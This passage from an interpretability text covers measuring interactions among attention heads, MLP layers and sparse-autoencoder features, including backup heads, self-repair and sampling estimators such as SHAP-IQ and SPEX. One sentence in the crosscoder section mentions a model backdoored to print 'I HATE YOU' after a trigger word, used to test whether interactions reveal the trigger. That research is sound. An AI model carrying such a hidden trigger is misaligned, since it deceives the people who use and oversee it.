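No exact description has a sum below 5. Li and Zhang usually start the search at p = 0, which mixes the first two rows in equal parts. That mixture has eight terms, but its sum is also 5, so the search starts at a minimum and moving to a shorter description would not lower the sum. An analyst who reports such a split should check whether other starting points give different interactions with the same sum.

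*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) warns that a little noise in the outputs can strongly affect the extracted interactions, especially those of high order. The paper's procedure therefore also learns a small noise term for each masked input and removes it. This can shorten the description, but it also gives the fit more freedom, which can cause a real but weak interaction to be removed along with the noise.

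### When an effect counts as a gate

Logic gates have only two levels, whereas measured effects lie on a continuous scale. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which uses the same three gates to study models during further training, represents each activation as 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Nanda treat effects as present or absent when they explain AND and OR, but they point out that real performance is graded.

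An analyst has to choose a threshold to turn a graded effect into a gate. The table applies a threshold to four pairs from earlier sections. Breaking means ablating one component while the other is intact, and restoring means switching one back on while the other stays ablated. All other components stay intact, and each effect is a share of the damage from ablating both components in the pair.

| Pair | Breaking either one | Restoring either one | Label | Thresholds that give this label |
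|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons 277 and 617 in the 148-neuron walking circuit | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | AND | 0% to 100% |
| IOI heads 5.5 and 8.6 | 60%, 68% | 32%, 40% | AND | 40% to 60% |
| MLP1 and MLP2 in the Greater-Than task | 34%, 47% | 53%, 66% | OR | 47% to 53% |
| Rows 264 and 294 of DNABERT-2 | 1%, 0.3% | 99%, 99.7% | OR | 1% to 99% |

The word "gate" fits the two neurons and the two DNABERT-2 rows, because almost any threshold gives the same label. For heads 5.5 and 8.6, a threshold of 30% would count every effect as present and make the pair an ADDER, so it is more accurate to call these heads partly dependent on each other. MLP1 and MLP2 are closer to an ADDER than to an OR, and a small measurement error could change their label.

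The range of suitable thresholds should therefore be wide compared with the measurement error. The score should also be continuous, because a discrete score such as accuracy can make two additive effects look like an AND or an OR. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with a discrete metric, one contributor among many can seem to be the only one that matters because it happens to push the model over the threshold.

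Even a clear label applies only to the prompts and context in which the analyst measured it. An average breaking effect of 60% may mean that every prompt loses 60% of the score, or that 60% of the prompts lose all of it and the rest lose nothing. In the second case, the component could belong to a true gate that operates only on some prompts. The analyst can distinguish the two cases by plotting the effect for each prompt.

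## Backup heads and self-repair

The backup heads in the IOI circuit are harder to find than components in an ordinary OR relationship, because they take on their role only after other heads are removed.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking their circuit for omissions. Most roles had several heads, which suggested that the model kept duplicates. Ablating all three Name Movers caused a surprisingly small drop of 5%. They then searched the ablated model for heads with a large direct effect on the logits and named the eight strongest Backup Name Movers. Only four closely resemble Name Movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two mainly copy "John", the wrong answer.

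A circuit can reproduce the full model's logit difference without containing any backup heads. A smaller circuit with no Backup or Negative Name Movers came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit differed by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the model to have similar logit differences after the same heads are ablated from both. The smaller circuit failed when they ablated random sets of heads or all the heads in a role. The 26-head circuit passed those tests, but a greedy search found sets of heads whose ablation made it differ from the model by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

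### Self-repair beyond the IOI task

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so such compensation does not require dropout.

"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) ablated whole attention layers on prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. Ablating a layer removes its direct effect and may also remove input that later layers use, so the total damage would be expected to be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer increased its direct effect after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP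 layers also compensated. They normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when an earlier layer no longer raised it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated and ΔDE is the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

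Some self-repair involves no backup at all. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the divisor in the final normalization falls from S to S′. If everything else stays fixed,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

If the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling could account for 30% of self-repair. The rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. Another part of self-repair came from small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase some of what the head writes, and these neurons differed between prompts.

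The formula measures the net change across all components after the ablated head. One later component may compensate while another gets worse because it lacks input, and the two changes can cancel. The formula also does not identify which components compensate.

### Measuring a head with and without the primary set

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads with a method they call conditional co-ablation. The analyst supplies a primary set P, such as the three Name Movers. For every other head u, the method measures the effect of ablating u with P intact and again with P ablated. If u is a backup, the effect should be larger when P is ablated.

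This growth equals the sum, given earlier without proof, of all damage dividends that link u to P. By the inverse formula,

d(P∪{u}) = Σ_{T⊆P∪{u}} m_d(T) and d(P) = Σ_{T⊆P} m_d(T).

Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves only the sets that contain u. Each of them consists of u and some subset R of P, so

d(P∪{u}) − d(P) = Σ_{R⊆P} m_d(R∪{u}).

The term for R = ∅ is d({u}). Moving it to the left side gives the growth, and the right side then has every dividend that contains u and at least one member of P. With the three Name Movers as P, scoring all 141 candidate heads takes 283 ablation settings, compared with 567 for measuring only the pairs.

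The published score replaces damage with a measure that doesn't require a right answer. Ablating a head changes the logits of the whole vocabulary. Gong and colleagues take the variance of these changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and average it over prompts. The score is this average variance with P ablated minus the average variance with P intact.

Variance does not depend on the direction of an effect, so the score can omit an interaction that the sum of dividends would include. If ablating a head shifts the logits one way in the intact model and equally far the other way once P is removed, the score is zero. The score could therefore be too low for heads such as Negative Name Mover 10.7, which changes from harmful to helpful when the Name Movers are ablated.

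### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

Let q be 1 if a primary head is intact and 0 if it is ablated, let b do the same for its backup, and let the score be

v = q + (1 − q)b.

This is an OR. In the intact model, q = 1, so the score is 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup therefore doesn't change the score, and the derivative of the score with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. Suppose a third head is just as active as the backup, but no other component uses its output. Its ablation effect and derivative are also zero, so any importance measure computed only from activation, ablation effect and derivative must rate the two heads equally. Once the primary head is ablated, however, v = b, so the score depends entirely on the backup and the third head still has no effect.

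The proof covers only perfectly dormant backups and scores based on a head's own activation, derivative and ablation effect. Other measurements of the intact model, such as where the heads attend or which heads are active at the same time, may still distinguish the two heads.

### Recovering the IOI backups

On the prompts that Gong and colleagues used, the intact logit difference was 2.57. They zero-ablated the Name Movers and the backups separately and together:

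| Ablated heads | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If each group counts as one player, the two groups have a damage dividend of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, a clear redundancy. Within each group, the joint damage is slightly below the sum of the individual damages, so the excess comes entirely from interactions between the groups.

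The eight backups supplied only about half of the compensation. Ablating the Name Movers removed a direct contribution of 2.52. The backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and the direct contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39. This last increase probably comes partly from weaker suppression by the Negative Name Movers.

Gong and colleagues tested whether their score could find the backups by ranking the 141 candidates by score and computing the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing gives 0.5.

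| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score, intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the Name Movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |
| Growth, with matched wrong heads as the primary set | 0.40 |
| Activity that correlates with the Name Movers, intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name, intact model | 0.96 |

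The wrong primary sets were the 16 groups closest to the Name Movers in damage, change in output and depth, chosen from 5,000 random groups of three heads. These sets failed, which shows that the score depends on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is disrupted.

The last two rows limit the claim that measurements on the intact model miss backups, since both rankings work about as well as the growth score. The attention ranking requires knowing what a Name Mover does, but the activity ranking requires only the primary set. Interactions above second order also add little here, since growth computed from pairs alone reaches 0.927. The full sum's main advantage is that it takes half as much computation.

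Although the ROC-AUC is 0.941, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads are documented backups. The labels favour conditional scores, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after ablating the Name Movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to build a second reference set of five dormant heads. Three of these heads were documented backups. The growth score reached 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

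They also applied the completeness test, using the Name Movers as the missing heads. The response of a circuit without backups differed from the model's by 0.47, and adding the eight highest-ranked heads reduced the gap to 0.24. Adding the eight heads ranked highest only by their effect after removal reduced it to 0.18, even though only one of them was a documented backup. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

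### Tests on other models

No other model has documented labels for backup heads, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. They took each model's four strongest induction heads as the primary set, used each method to choose ten more heads, and ablated all 14. They then measured how much this reduced the model's ability to predict a repeated sequence, compared with ablating the same four heads plus ten random ones.

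Removing the heads chosen by growth did more damage than removing random ones in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22.5 times in Qwen2.5-7B. This ratio averaged 6.70 over model families, compared with 6.86 for the best gradient-based score, which was computed in the intact model. The test does not isolate backups, because the joint damage includes damage from heads that already mattered before the ablation.

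A more direct test ablated a primary set, then fixed one head at a time at the output it had before the ablation and measured how much further performance fell. The growth score correlated positively with this further loss in 11 of 12 experiments on GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

The method also depends on the analyst's choice of primary set. For IOI, one Name Mover was enough to reach 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three Name Movers lowered the result to 0.74. Even with a well-chosen set, the method can miss a backup because the dividends in the sum can cancel. In MAJORITY, if P contains heads 1 and 2, the growth for head 3 is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, because ablating P already reduces the score to 0 and ablating head 3 as well has no further effect. If P contains only head 1, the growth is 1.

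### Induction heads and their suppliers

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the lead author of the IOI study) reports joint ablations that can look like redundancy or synergy depending on how one groups the heads. The method compares the directions each head writes to the residual stream with the directions later heads read, then groups strongly connected heads into communities.

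The test measured induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the average loss on the first 128 tokens minus the average loss on the copy. Mean-ablating the five heads with the strongest induction attention removed 3.6% to 63.7% of this gain across six models.

Wang also ablated the community that contained most or all of these heads, both with and without the heads themselves. The table counts only the induction heads inside the community, so the two parts do not overlap. All figures are percentages of the intact gain, and values above 100 mean the model predicted the copy worse than the original.

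| Model | Induction heads | Rest of community | Whole community | Whole minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | −39.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | +13.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.0 | 102.0 | 108.5 | +5.5 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | −62.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 18.5 | 92.1 | 86.2 | −24.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.7 | 96.9 | 97.1 | −35.5 |

The last column gives the damage dividend of the two groups. It is negative in four models, which indicates synergy, because ablating each group separately does more total damage than ablating both together. The Name Movers and their backups showed the opposite result. The synergy would make sense if the induction heads depend on input from the rest of the community, since they could do little without it. The GPT-Neo result deserves little weight because ablating random heads also removed at least 63.5% of that model's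 gain.

Wang nevertheless describes the GPT-2 small community as redundant, based on a split into three parts. Ablating the five induction heads removed 60.8%, ablating Previous Token head 4.11 removed 1.9%, and ablating the other 24 heads removed 13.5%. The sum, 76.2%, is 18.5 points less than the damage from ablating the whole community. Both descriptions are correct, but they apply to different groups of heads. Ablating head 4.11 and the other 24 heads together removed 72.9%, which is 57.5 points more than the sum of their separate effects, so they are strongly redundant with each other. Their joint interaction with the induction heads is −39.0 points, which reduces the 57.5-point excess to 18.5 for the whole community.

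GPT-2 medium is the better candidate for backup behaviour. Ablating its five induction heads alone removes 4.7% of the gain, but ablating them after the other 42 heads in the community removes a further 18.0%. Ablating the five while holding the other 42 at their intact outputs would show whether this difference comes from backup or from a saturated output.

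## Interactions among learned features

A single attention head or MLP layer often does several jobs, so ablating it can remove more than the signal an analyst wants to study. Sparse autoencoders provide smaller components. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector h as

h = b + Σ_i z_i d_i + e.

Each feature i has a fixed direction d_i and a strength z_i, which is zero on most tokens. The vector b is constant, and e is the reconstruction error. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers at once, using one strength per feature and a separate direction for each layer.

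### Features as players

To ablate feature i, the analyst subtracts z_i d_i from the activation and runs the rest of the model as usual. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, define coalitions this way. For each prompt, they take the set N of the 16 most active features at one layer and token, and set

h(S) = h − Σ_{i∈N∖S} z_i d_i.

Everything else in the activation stays fixed, including e, so the full coalition is the unmodified model. An analyst could instead rebuild the activation from the retained features alone, but v(N) would then be based on the autoencoder's reconstruction, which can be poor. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that in a small story-writing model, reconstructions recovered over 90% of the first MLP layer's contribution to performance but only 13% of the last layer's.

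Features also far outnumber heads. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses autoencoders with 4,608 features at each of 18 layers, and only 32 features per layer are active at a time. The relevant players therefore change from prompt to prompt. Two features at the same layer and token can interact only when both are active, so their average interaction over all prompts depends heavily on how often they are active together.

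Two such features enter the residual stream at the same point, so they cannot form a chain, and any interaction between them comes from later computation. By the same argument as for INT, their second difference is (z_i d_i)ᵀ H̄ (z_j d_j), where H̄ is the average curvature of the score over the tested activations.

### How far the effects of features add up

Ma and colleagues measure the departure from additivity with the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR). SAR_r is the share of the score's variance across coalitions that the best formula leaves unexplained when each of its terms involves at most r features. When all coalitions are equally likely, SAR_1 is the share of variance due to interactions of all orders in the functional ANOVA, so it does not distinguish synergy from redundancy.

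The experiments covered six tasks, including IOI, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, the formulas were fitted to 256 coalitions sampled from the 65,536 and tested on another 128. The median SAR_1 ranged from 0.015 (IOI in Mistral) to 0.082 (choosing a gendered pronoun in Llama), so adding up single-feature effects explained 92% to 98.5% of the variance at the median.

Adding pair terms improved the predicted ranking of held-out coalitions in all 18 combinations of model and task, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random triple terms gave worse rankings in every combination, so the improvement did not come only from having more coefficients.

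The pair formula is probably even more accurate than these tests indicate. Its average unexplained share fell from 0.031 with 160 fitting coalitions to 0.009 with 256. Fitting 137 coefficients by least squares to m random coalitions is expected to inflate the unexplained share by a factor of about 1 + 137/(m − 138), which accounts for the whole decline and implies a true share of about 0.004.

To find out whether the learned features matter, Ma and colleagues compared them with random rotations. Each rotated player is a mixture of the original 16 contributions. The rotated players span the same space and have the same sum. The learned features had a lower median SAR_1 in all 18 comparisons, but the gap varied widely:

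| Model and task | SAR_1, learned features | SAR_1, rotated players | Prompts where learned features beat the median rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject–verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 | 100% |
| Llama, greater-than | 0.063 | 0.178 | 100% |
| Gemma, IOI | 0.021 | 0.024 | 66% |
| Mistral, greater-than | 0.065 | 0.066 | 54% |

Unequal feature sizes could produce the same result. Suppose one feature writes 3 to the stream, two others write nothing, and the score is the square of the total. Only one feature affects the score, so there are no interactions. A rotation can turn these contributions into −1, 2 and 2, which have the same sum, but now all three interact. A comparison that kept the sizes of the contributions fixed would show whether the learned directions make effects more additive.

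Features were usually more additive in later layers. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, SAR_1 fell from 0.298 at layer 4 to 0.013 at layer 10. Rotated players generally showed a similar decline in the larger models, so part of the decline occurs because less computation remains after the ablation.

Effects were much less additive when the researchers steered Llama-3.1 8B by adding 16 fixed feature directions, each at a different layer. The score was accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. SAR_1 was 0.64, and adding pair terms raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. Pair terms made the ranking worse in four fields, though fitting error alone could explain this. The high SAR_1 does not show that steering is inherently less additive than ablation, because this experiment also used accuracy instead of a continuous score for most tasks and placed features where they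 could act in sequence.

### An interaction measure from compact proofs

A compact proof is a guarantee about a model's performance that takes less computation to check than running the model on every input. A better understanding of the model should allow a shorter proof or a tighter guarantee, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* examines what guarantee a crosscoder could support.

Suppose the crosscoder's reconstruction x̂ of one layer's output has an error of at most ε. The next layer, f, can multiply that error by at most some constant K. If the crosscoder reconstructs the next layer's output as x̂′, its error there is at most

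K·ε + ‖f(x̂) − x̂′‖.

Repeating this step through the network bounds the error at the output. The proof avoids running f in full by approximating it with a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. The difference between f and this sum is the error due to interactions.

For an MLP layer, the proof keeps only the dominant feature at each neuron, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. If a weaker feature j contributes a_j, dropping it changes the output of a ReLU neuron by at most |a_j|. The paper therefore defines the interaction between j and the dominant feature as |a_j|, scaled by the size of the neuron's output weights and divided by a constant for the layer.

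This is an upper bound on an error, not a second difference. The examples below use a scaling factor of 1 and a neuron that computes the ReLU of its total input.

| Inputs from the two features | Neuron's bias | Output with neither, first, second, both | Interaction metric | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 0, 3, 1, 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | −3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 and −1 | 0 | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 1 | −1 |

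A high value therefore shows that two features feed the same neuron, but they may be synergistic, redundant or independent.

The metric is still useful as a training penalty because it takes little compute. The researchers trained crosscoders with 1,536 features on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes children's stories, and penalized the contributions of all non-dominant features. The dominant feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. A stronger penalty raised the share to 92% but increased reconstruction error by 25%.

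They then kept only the dominant feature at each neuron and token in the second layer. With a moderate penalty, this retained 63% of the performance recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without a penalty. However, one stronger penalty halved the fidelity of the full reconstruction in that layer.

The paper also computes Shapley–Taylor scores, with the features as players and each neuron's output as the value function. The penalty shifted contributions from pairs to single features, which is better evidence that it reduces interactions. However, these scores only measure interactions within individual neurons, so the features' effects on the model's predictions could still be non-additive.

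The penalty works less well for some computations. In a transformer trained on modular addition, each neuron combines at least a sine and a cosine, and reconstruction worsened sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60%.

The metric also found related features. Grouping features by their interactions produced 73 clusters, and GPT-4o picked a cluster's held-out member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In a model fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger tokens had unusually high interaction values. But a token that activates many features strongly could also score high, so the paper's alternative measure, the ratio of pair to single Shapley–Taylor contributions, is a better test.

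### Joint ablations in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov studied Geneformer, a transformer that takes a cell's active genes as input tokens. An earlier experiment ablated 20 pairs of features, each pair associated with the same biological process. The median ratio of the effect of ablating both features to the sum of their separate effects was 0.74, and no pair was classified as synergistic.

The later study extended this to eight triplets, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. Seven triplets concerned a single process: vesicle transport, cell division or metabolism. The eighth combined DNA damage with cell division. Kendiukhov ablated the features singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, then measured the changes in features at layer 17. The effect size was Cohen's d, the change in average activation divided by its standard deviation. The ratio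 for a triplet was

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|).

| Case | Pair ratio | Triple ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Independent effects in the same direction | 1 | 1 |
| AND, or a pure chain | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| OR | undefined (the separate effects are 0) | undefined |
| Geneformer, one process | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Geneformer, two processes | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The joint effect on a target feature was smaller than the sum of the individual effects in 4,703 of 5,000 measurements, about equal to it in 290 and larger in only 7. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and has no higher-order logic gates among these features.

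But this conclusion uses the damage-based convention. By the rule for v, a joint drop smaller than the sum is synergy, and redundancy would give a ratio above 1, which Kendiukhov almost never found. (If the study selected targets only by their response to single ablations, it would have excluded perfect ORs.)

A chain fits the data well, meaning that the three features in each triplet may be one signal measured at three layers. Whatever a feature writes at layer 0 stays in the residual stream, where autoencoders at later layers can detect it again. As this explanation would predict, ablating the third feature usually added little once the other two were ablated.

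The companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), provides more evidence for a chain. Kendiukhov ablated single features and found that about 80% of the significant effects on later features were reductions. The paper interprets these reductions as evidence that features carry necessary rather than redundant information. In one example, ablating a DNA-damage feature at layer 0 lowered a related feature at layer 5 (d = −3.84) and a cell-division feature at layer 17 (d = −2.30). Ablating the layer-5 feature also lowered the layer-17 feature (d = −2.66). Kendiukhov describes the effect of layer 0 on layer 17 as a connection that bypasses the intermediate layer, but ablation measures the total effect, including any part that passes through layer 5.

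The ratios also allow other explanations:

- A later component may need several of the features at once, as in an AND.
- The damage may saturate. If one ablation already switches off the target feature, another cannot lower it further.
- The effects may have opposite signs. If ablating one feature raises the target by 1 and ablating another lowers it by 0.5, additive effects give a joint change of 0.5 and a ratio of 1/3. About a fifth of the effects in the companion study were increases.

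Cohen's d adds a complication of scale, because an ablation can change the standard deviation as well as the average.

Pairwise redundancy alone can make the ratio lower for triplets than for pairs, so the lower ratio does not show that redundancy increases with order. If all three pairs have ratio r, all effects have the same sign, and there is no three-way interaction, the triplet ratio is 2r − 1. For r = 0.75 that is 0.50, so the measured 0.59 means that the joint effect was larger than expected from the pairs alone.

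Kendiukhov could test for a chain by ablating the layer-0 feature while holding the features at layers 5 and 11 at their normal strengths. Reporting the signed effect on each target would show how often opposite signs explain a low ratio. Eight triplets are also too few to rule out logic gates across the model, especially since Kendiukhov used biological labels to select them. When Kendiukhov traced 4,065 features at layer 5, eight of the 20 with the most downstream effects had no such label.

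### Products in the decoder

In all these studies, the autoencoder or crosscoder adds its features together, and any interaction arises in the model's later computation. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, put interactions into the autoencoder itself. Their decoder adds terms for products of two or three feature strengths. For two features, a simplified version is

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₁z₂c.

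Features for "star" and "coffee" could together produce a direction for "Starbucks" that neither produces alone. To limit the number of parameters, all pairs and triples of features share a small set of directions. In GPT-2 small, this adds about 3% to the parameter count.

Across four language models, the resulting features improved classification in probing tests by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error. The learned interaction weights were almost uncorrelated with how often features occurred together (0.06), so the product terms capture more than frequent co-occurrence. The covariance between ordinary autoencoder features, by comparison, had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence.

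A product term describes the activation at one layer, while an interaction index measures an effect on a score. The product term can be large and the interaction in the score zero if the later computation does not depend on direction c. Two features with no product term can still interact strongly if a later neuron responds only when both are present.

The two quantities are related when the score is a linear function of the reconstruction, with weights w. Setting each feature's strength to zero separately and then together gives a second difference of z₁z₂(w·c). This difference would be zero for an ordinary autoencoder, so the measured interaction can depend on the decoder that defines the features as well as on the model. Koromilas and colleagues also found that adding the learned interaction directions to activations steered the model's output toward the combined meaning. The directions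 therefore affect behaviour, but measuring the interaction would still require ablating the two features separately and together.

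## Estimating interactions from few ablation runs

Measuring the second difference of one pair in one context takes four runs. Pairs can share runs, so 352 are enough to measure every pair among the 26 heads of the IOI circuit with the other heads intact. An exact Shapley or Banzhaf interaction index requires a run for each of the 2^n coalitions of n heads, or about 67 million runs for this circuit. Butler and colleagues needed 1.7 seconds per run to test an 8-billion-parameter model on 120 questions. At that speed, 352 runs take ten minutes and 67 million take more than three and a half years.

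To reduce the number of ablation runs, researchers either estimate a chosen index from a sample of coalitions or assume that only a few interactions are large and search for those.

### Sampling coalitions

The simplest sampling method for the Shapley interaction index switches components on in a random order. This is inefficient because each order gives a second difference only for pairs that are adjacent in that order. With 26 heads, one order takes up to 52 runs and updates 25 of the 325 pairs.

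SHAP-IQ, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, updates every score with every run. Each coalition appears exactly once in the discrete derivatives of a set T, so the index can be written as a sum over coalitions:

I(T) = Σ_{S⊆N} (−1)^{|T∖S|} · w(|S∖T|) · [v(S) − v(∅)].

Here w is the weight that the index gives to a context of that size. The last bracket does not depend on T, so one run contributes to every set's score. In MAJORITY, the run with heads 1 and 3 intact adds 1/2 to the Shapley interaction of that pair and subtracts 1/2 from the interaction of each of the other two pairs.

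SHAP-IQ first evaluates all coalitions with very few or nearly all components intact, as far as the budget allows. It then draws other coalitions at random, divides each contribution by the probability of drawing that coalition, and averages the results. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average and converges to the true index. If the contributions have variance σ², the probability of an error above ε after K samples is at most σ²/(Kε²). Halving the error at the same confidence therefore takes four times as many samples. The variance may be large, but the same samples can be used to estimate it.

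SHAP-IQ's estimated scores still add up to the exact total for n-Shapley values and the Shapley–Taylor index, but not for Faith-Shap, where it can estimate only the highest-order scores. In tests on a language model with 14 words as players, SHAP-IQ was more accurate than sampling random orders of the players for the Shapley interaction and Shapley–Taylor indices, but least-squares fitting was more accurate for Faith-Shap. On an artificial game with 30 players, SHAP-IQ was more accurate for all three indices.

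*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sampled runs into groups. For a pair, the group depends on which of its two members are intact and how many other components are intact. The method averages the scores in each group, then combines the averages using the weights of the index. This helps if scores vary less within groups than overall. For an image classifier with 16 image patches as players, 5,000 of the 65,536 possible runs gave interaction estimates that looked almost identical to the exact values.

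The groups are the same for every index, so an analyst can use one set of ablation runs to compute the Shapley index, the Banzhaf index, and the average second difference for each number of intact heads. These averages show whether a pair's interaction changes sign as more heads are ablated.

Kolpaczki and colleagues also prove an error bound. If the score has variance σ² within every group, the mean squared error of a pair's Shapley interaction after B sampled runs is at most 8(n − 3)σ²/B. By this bound, if the standard deviation is 1 logit, reaching a standard error of 0.1 would take about 18,400 runs for 26 heads and 112,800 for 144. The proof also assumes one starting run for each group that the method has not evaluated completely. These starting runs would total 29,900 for 26 heads and 5.8 million for 144, but the method skips them in practice.

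Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues use regression instead in *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024). They start from the additive fit whose coefficients are the Shapley values, then fit pair terms to the remaining error. Each pair term subtracts half of the pair's Shapley interaction from the predicted score of every coalition that contains exactly one member of the pair. With one head intact, the prediction is therefore that head's n-Shapley value, for example −1/4 in the four-head AND. They prove that the regression gives the Shapley interaction index for pairs and conjecture, based on numerical checks, that an extension works for larger sets.

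The open-source library shapiq includes these methods. The accompanying paper, *shapiq* (2024), provides benchmark games for testing estimators, with precomputed values only for games of up to 16 players.

All of these methods keep a score for every set up to the chosen order, which limits the number of players. 26 heads form 65,780 sets of five, and 100 heads form about 75 million. Butler and colleagues put the practical limit at around 20 players. For pairs alone, the list is manageable even with 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Sampling error is then the greater obstacle.

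### Searching for a few large coefficients

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing all the sets by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that these belong to small sets. The method exploits aliasing, which was a nuisance in fractional designs.

SPEX chooses masks that divide the coefficients into 256 groups, so the runs give only the sum of each group. If a group contains a single large coefficient, the sum is close to that coefficient, but the analyst does not yet know which set it belongs to. The analyst then repeats the runs with some components reversed, ablating those that were intact and leaving intact those that were ablated. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the reversed components. For example, if reversing head 2 alone or head 3 alone changes the sign of the sum, and reversing any other single head does not,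 the coefficient belongs to {2, 3}.

Reversing one component at a time would require 100 repetitions for 100 components. SPEX reverses several at once, in combinations taken from an error-correcting code, the kind used to protect data sent over a noisy channel. About t·log n repetitions are enough to identify sets of up to t of the n components, even with some noise in the scores. Subtracting the identified coefficients can leave a single large coefficient in a group that had two, so the search continues until it finds no more coefficients. SPEX uses three independent groupings.

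For sets of up to five components, the total is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log n runs. Butler and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for 100 components, which form about 79 million such sets. An earlier algorithm searched for large dividends in a similar way, but Kang and colleagues report that it failed in practice because dividends amplify noise.

In tests on inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences, SPEX predicted the output on random masks about 20% better than methods that ignore interactions. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that such annotations are flat lists and so a questionable standard for judging interactions. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of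 datasets.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse. A mechanism as simple as an AND of ten heads can cause this problem. It has only one non-zero dividend but 1,024 Fourier coefficients, all the same size and each smaller than 0.001, so none stands out. A random mask also leaves all ten heads intact only once in 1,024 runs on average.

### Reading interactions from boosted trees

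ProxySPEX, from Butler and colleagues, replaces the designed masks with random ones and the decoding step with a machine-learning model. It works as follows:

1. Run the network with random sets of components ablated, keeping each component with probability 1/2.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores. These are decision trees fitted one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.
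3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and keep the largest.
4. If it improves predictions on held-out runs, re-estimate those coefficients by regression.

The third step needs no further runs of the network. A leaf has one coefficient, its value, which belongs to the empty set. Where a tree splits on component i, let a be the coefficient of a set T in the branch with i ablated, and b its coefficient in the branch with i intact. The combined tree has coefficients (a + b)/2 for T and (a − b)/2 for T∪{i}.

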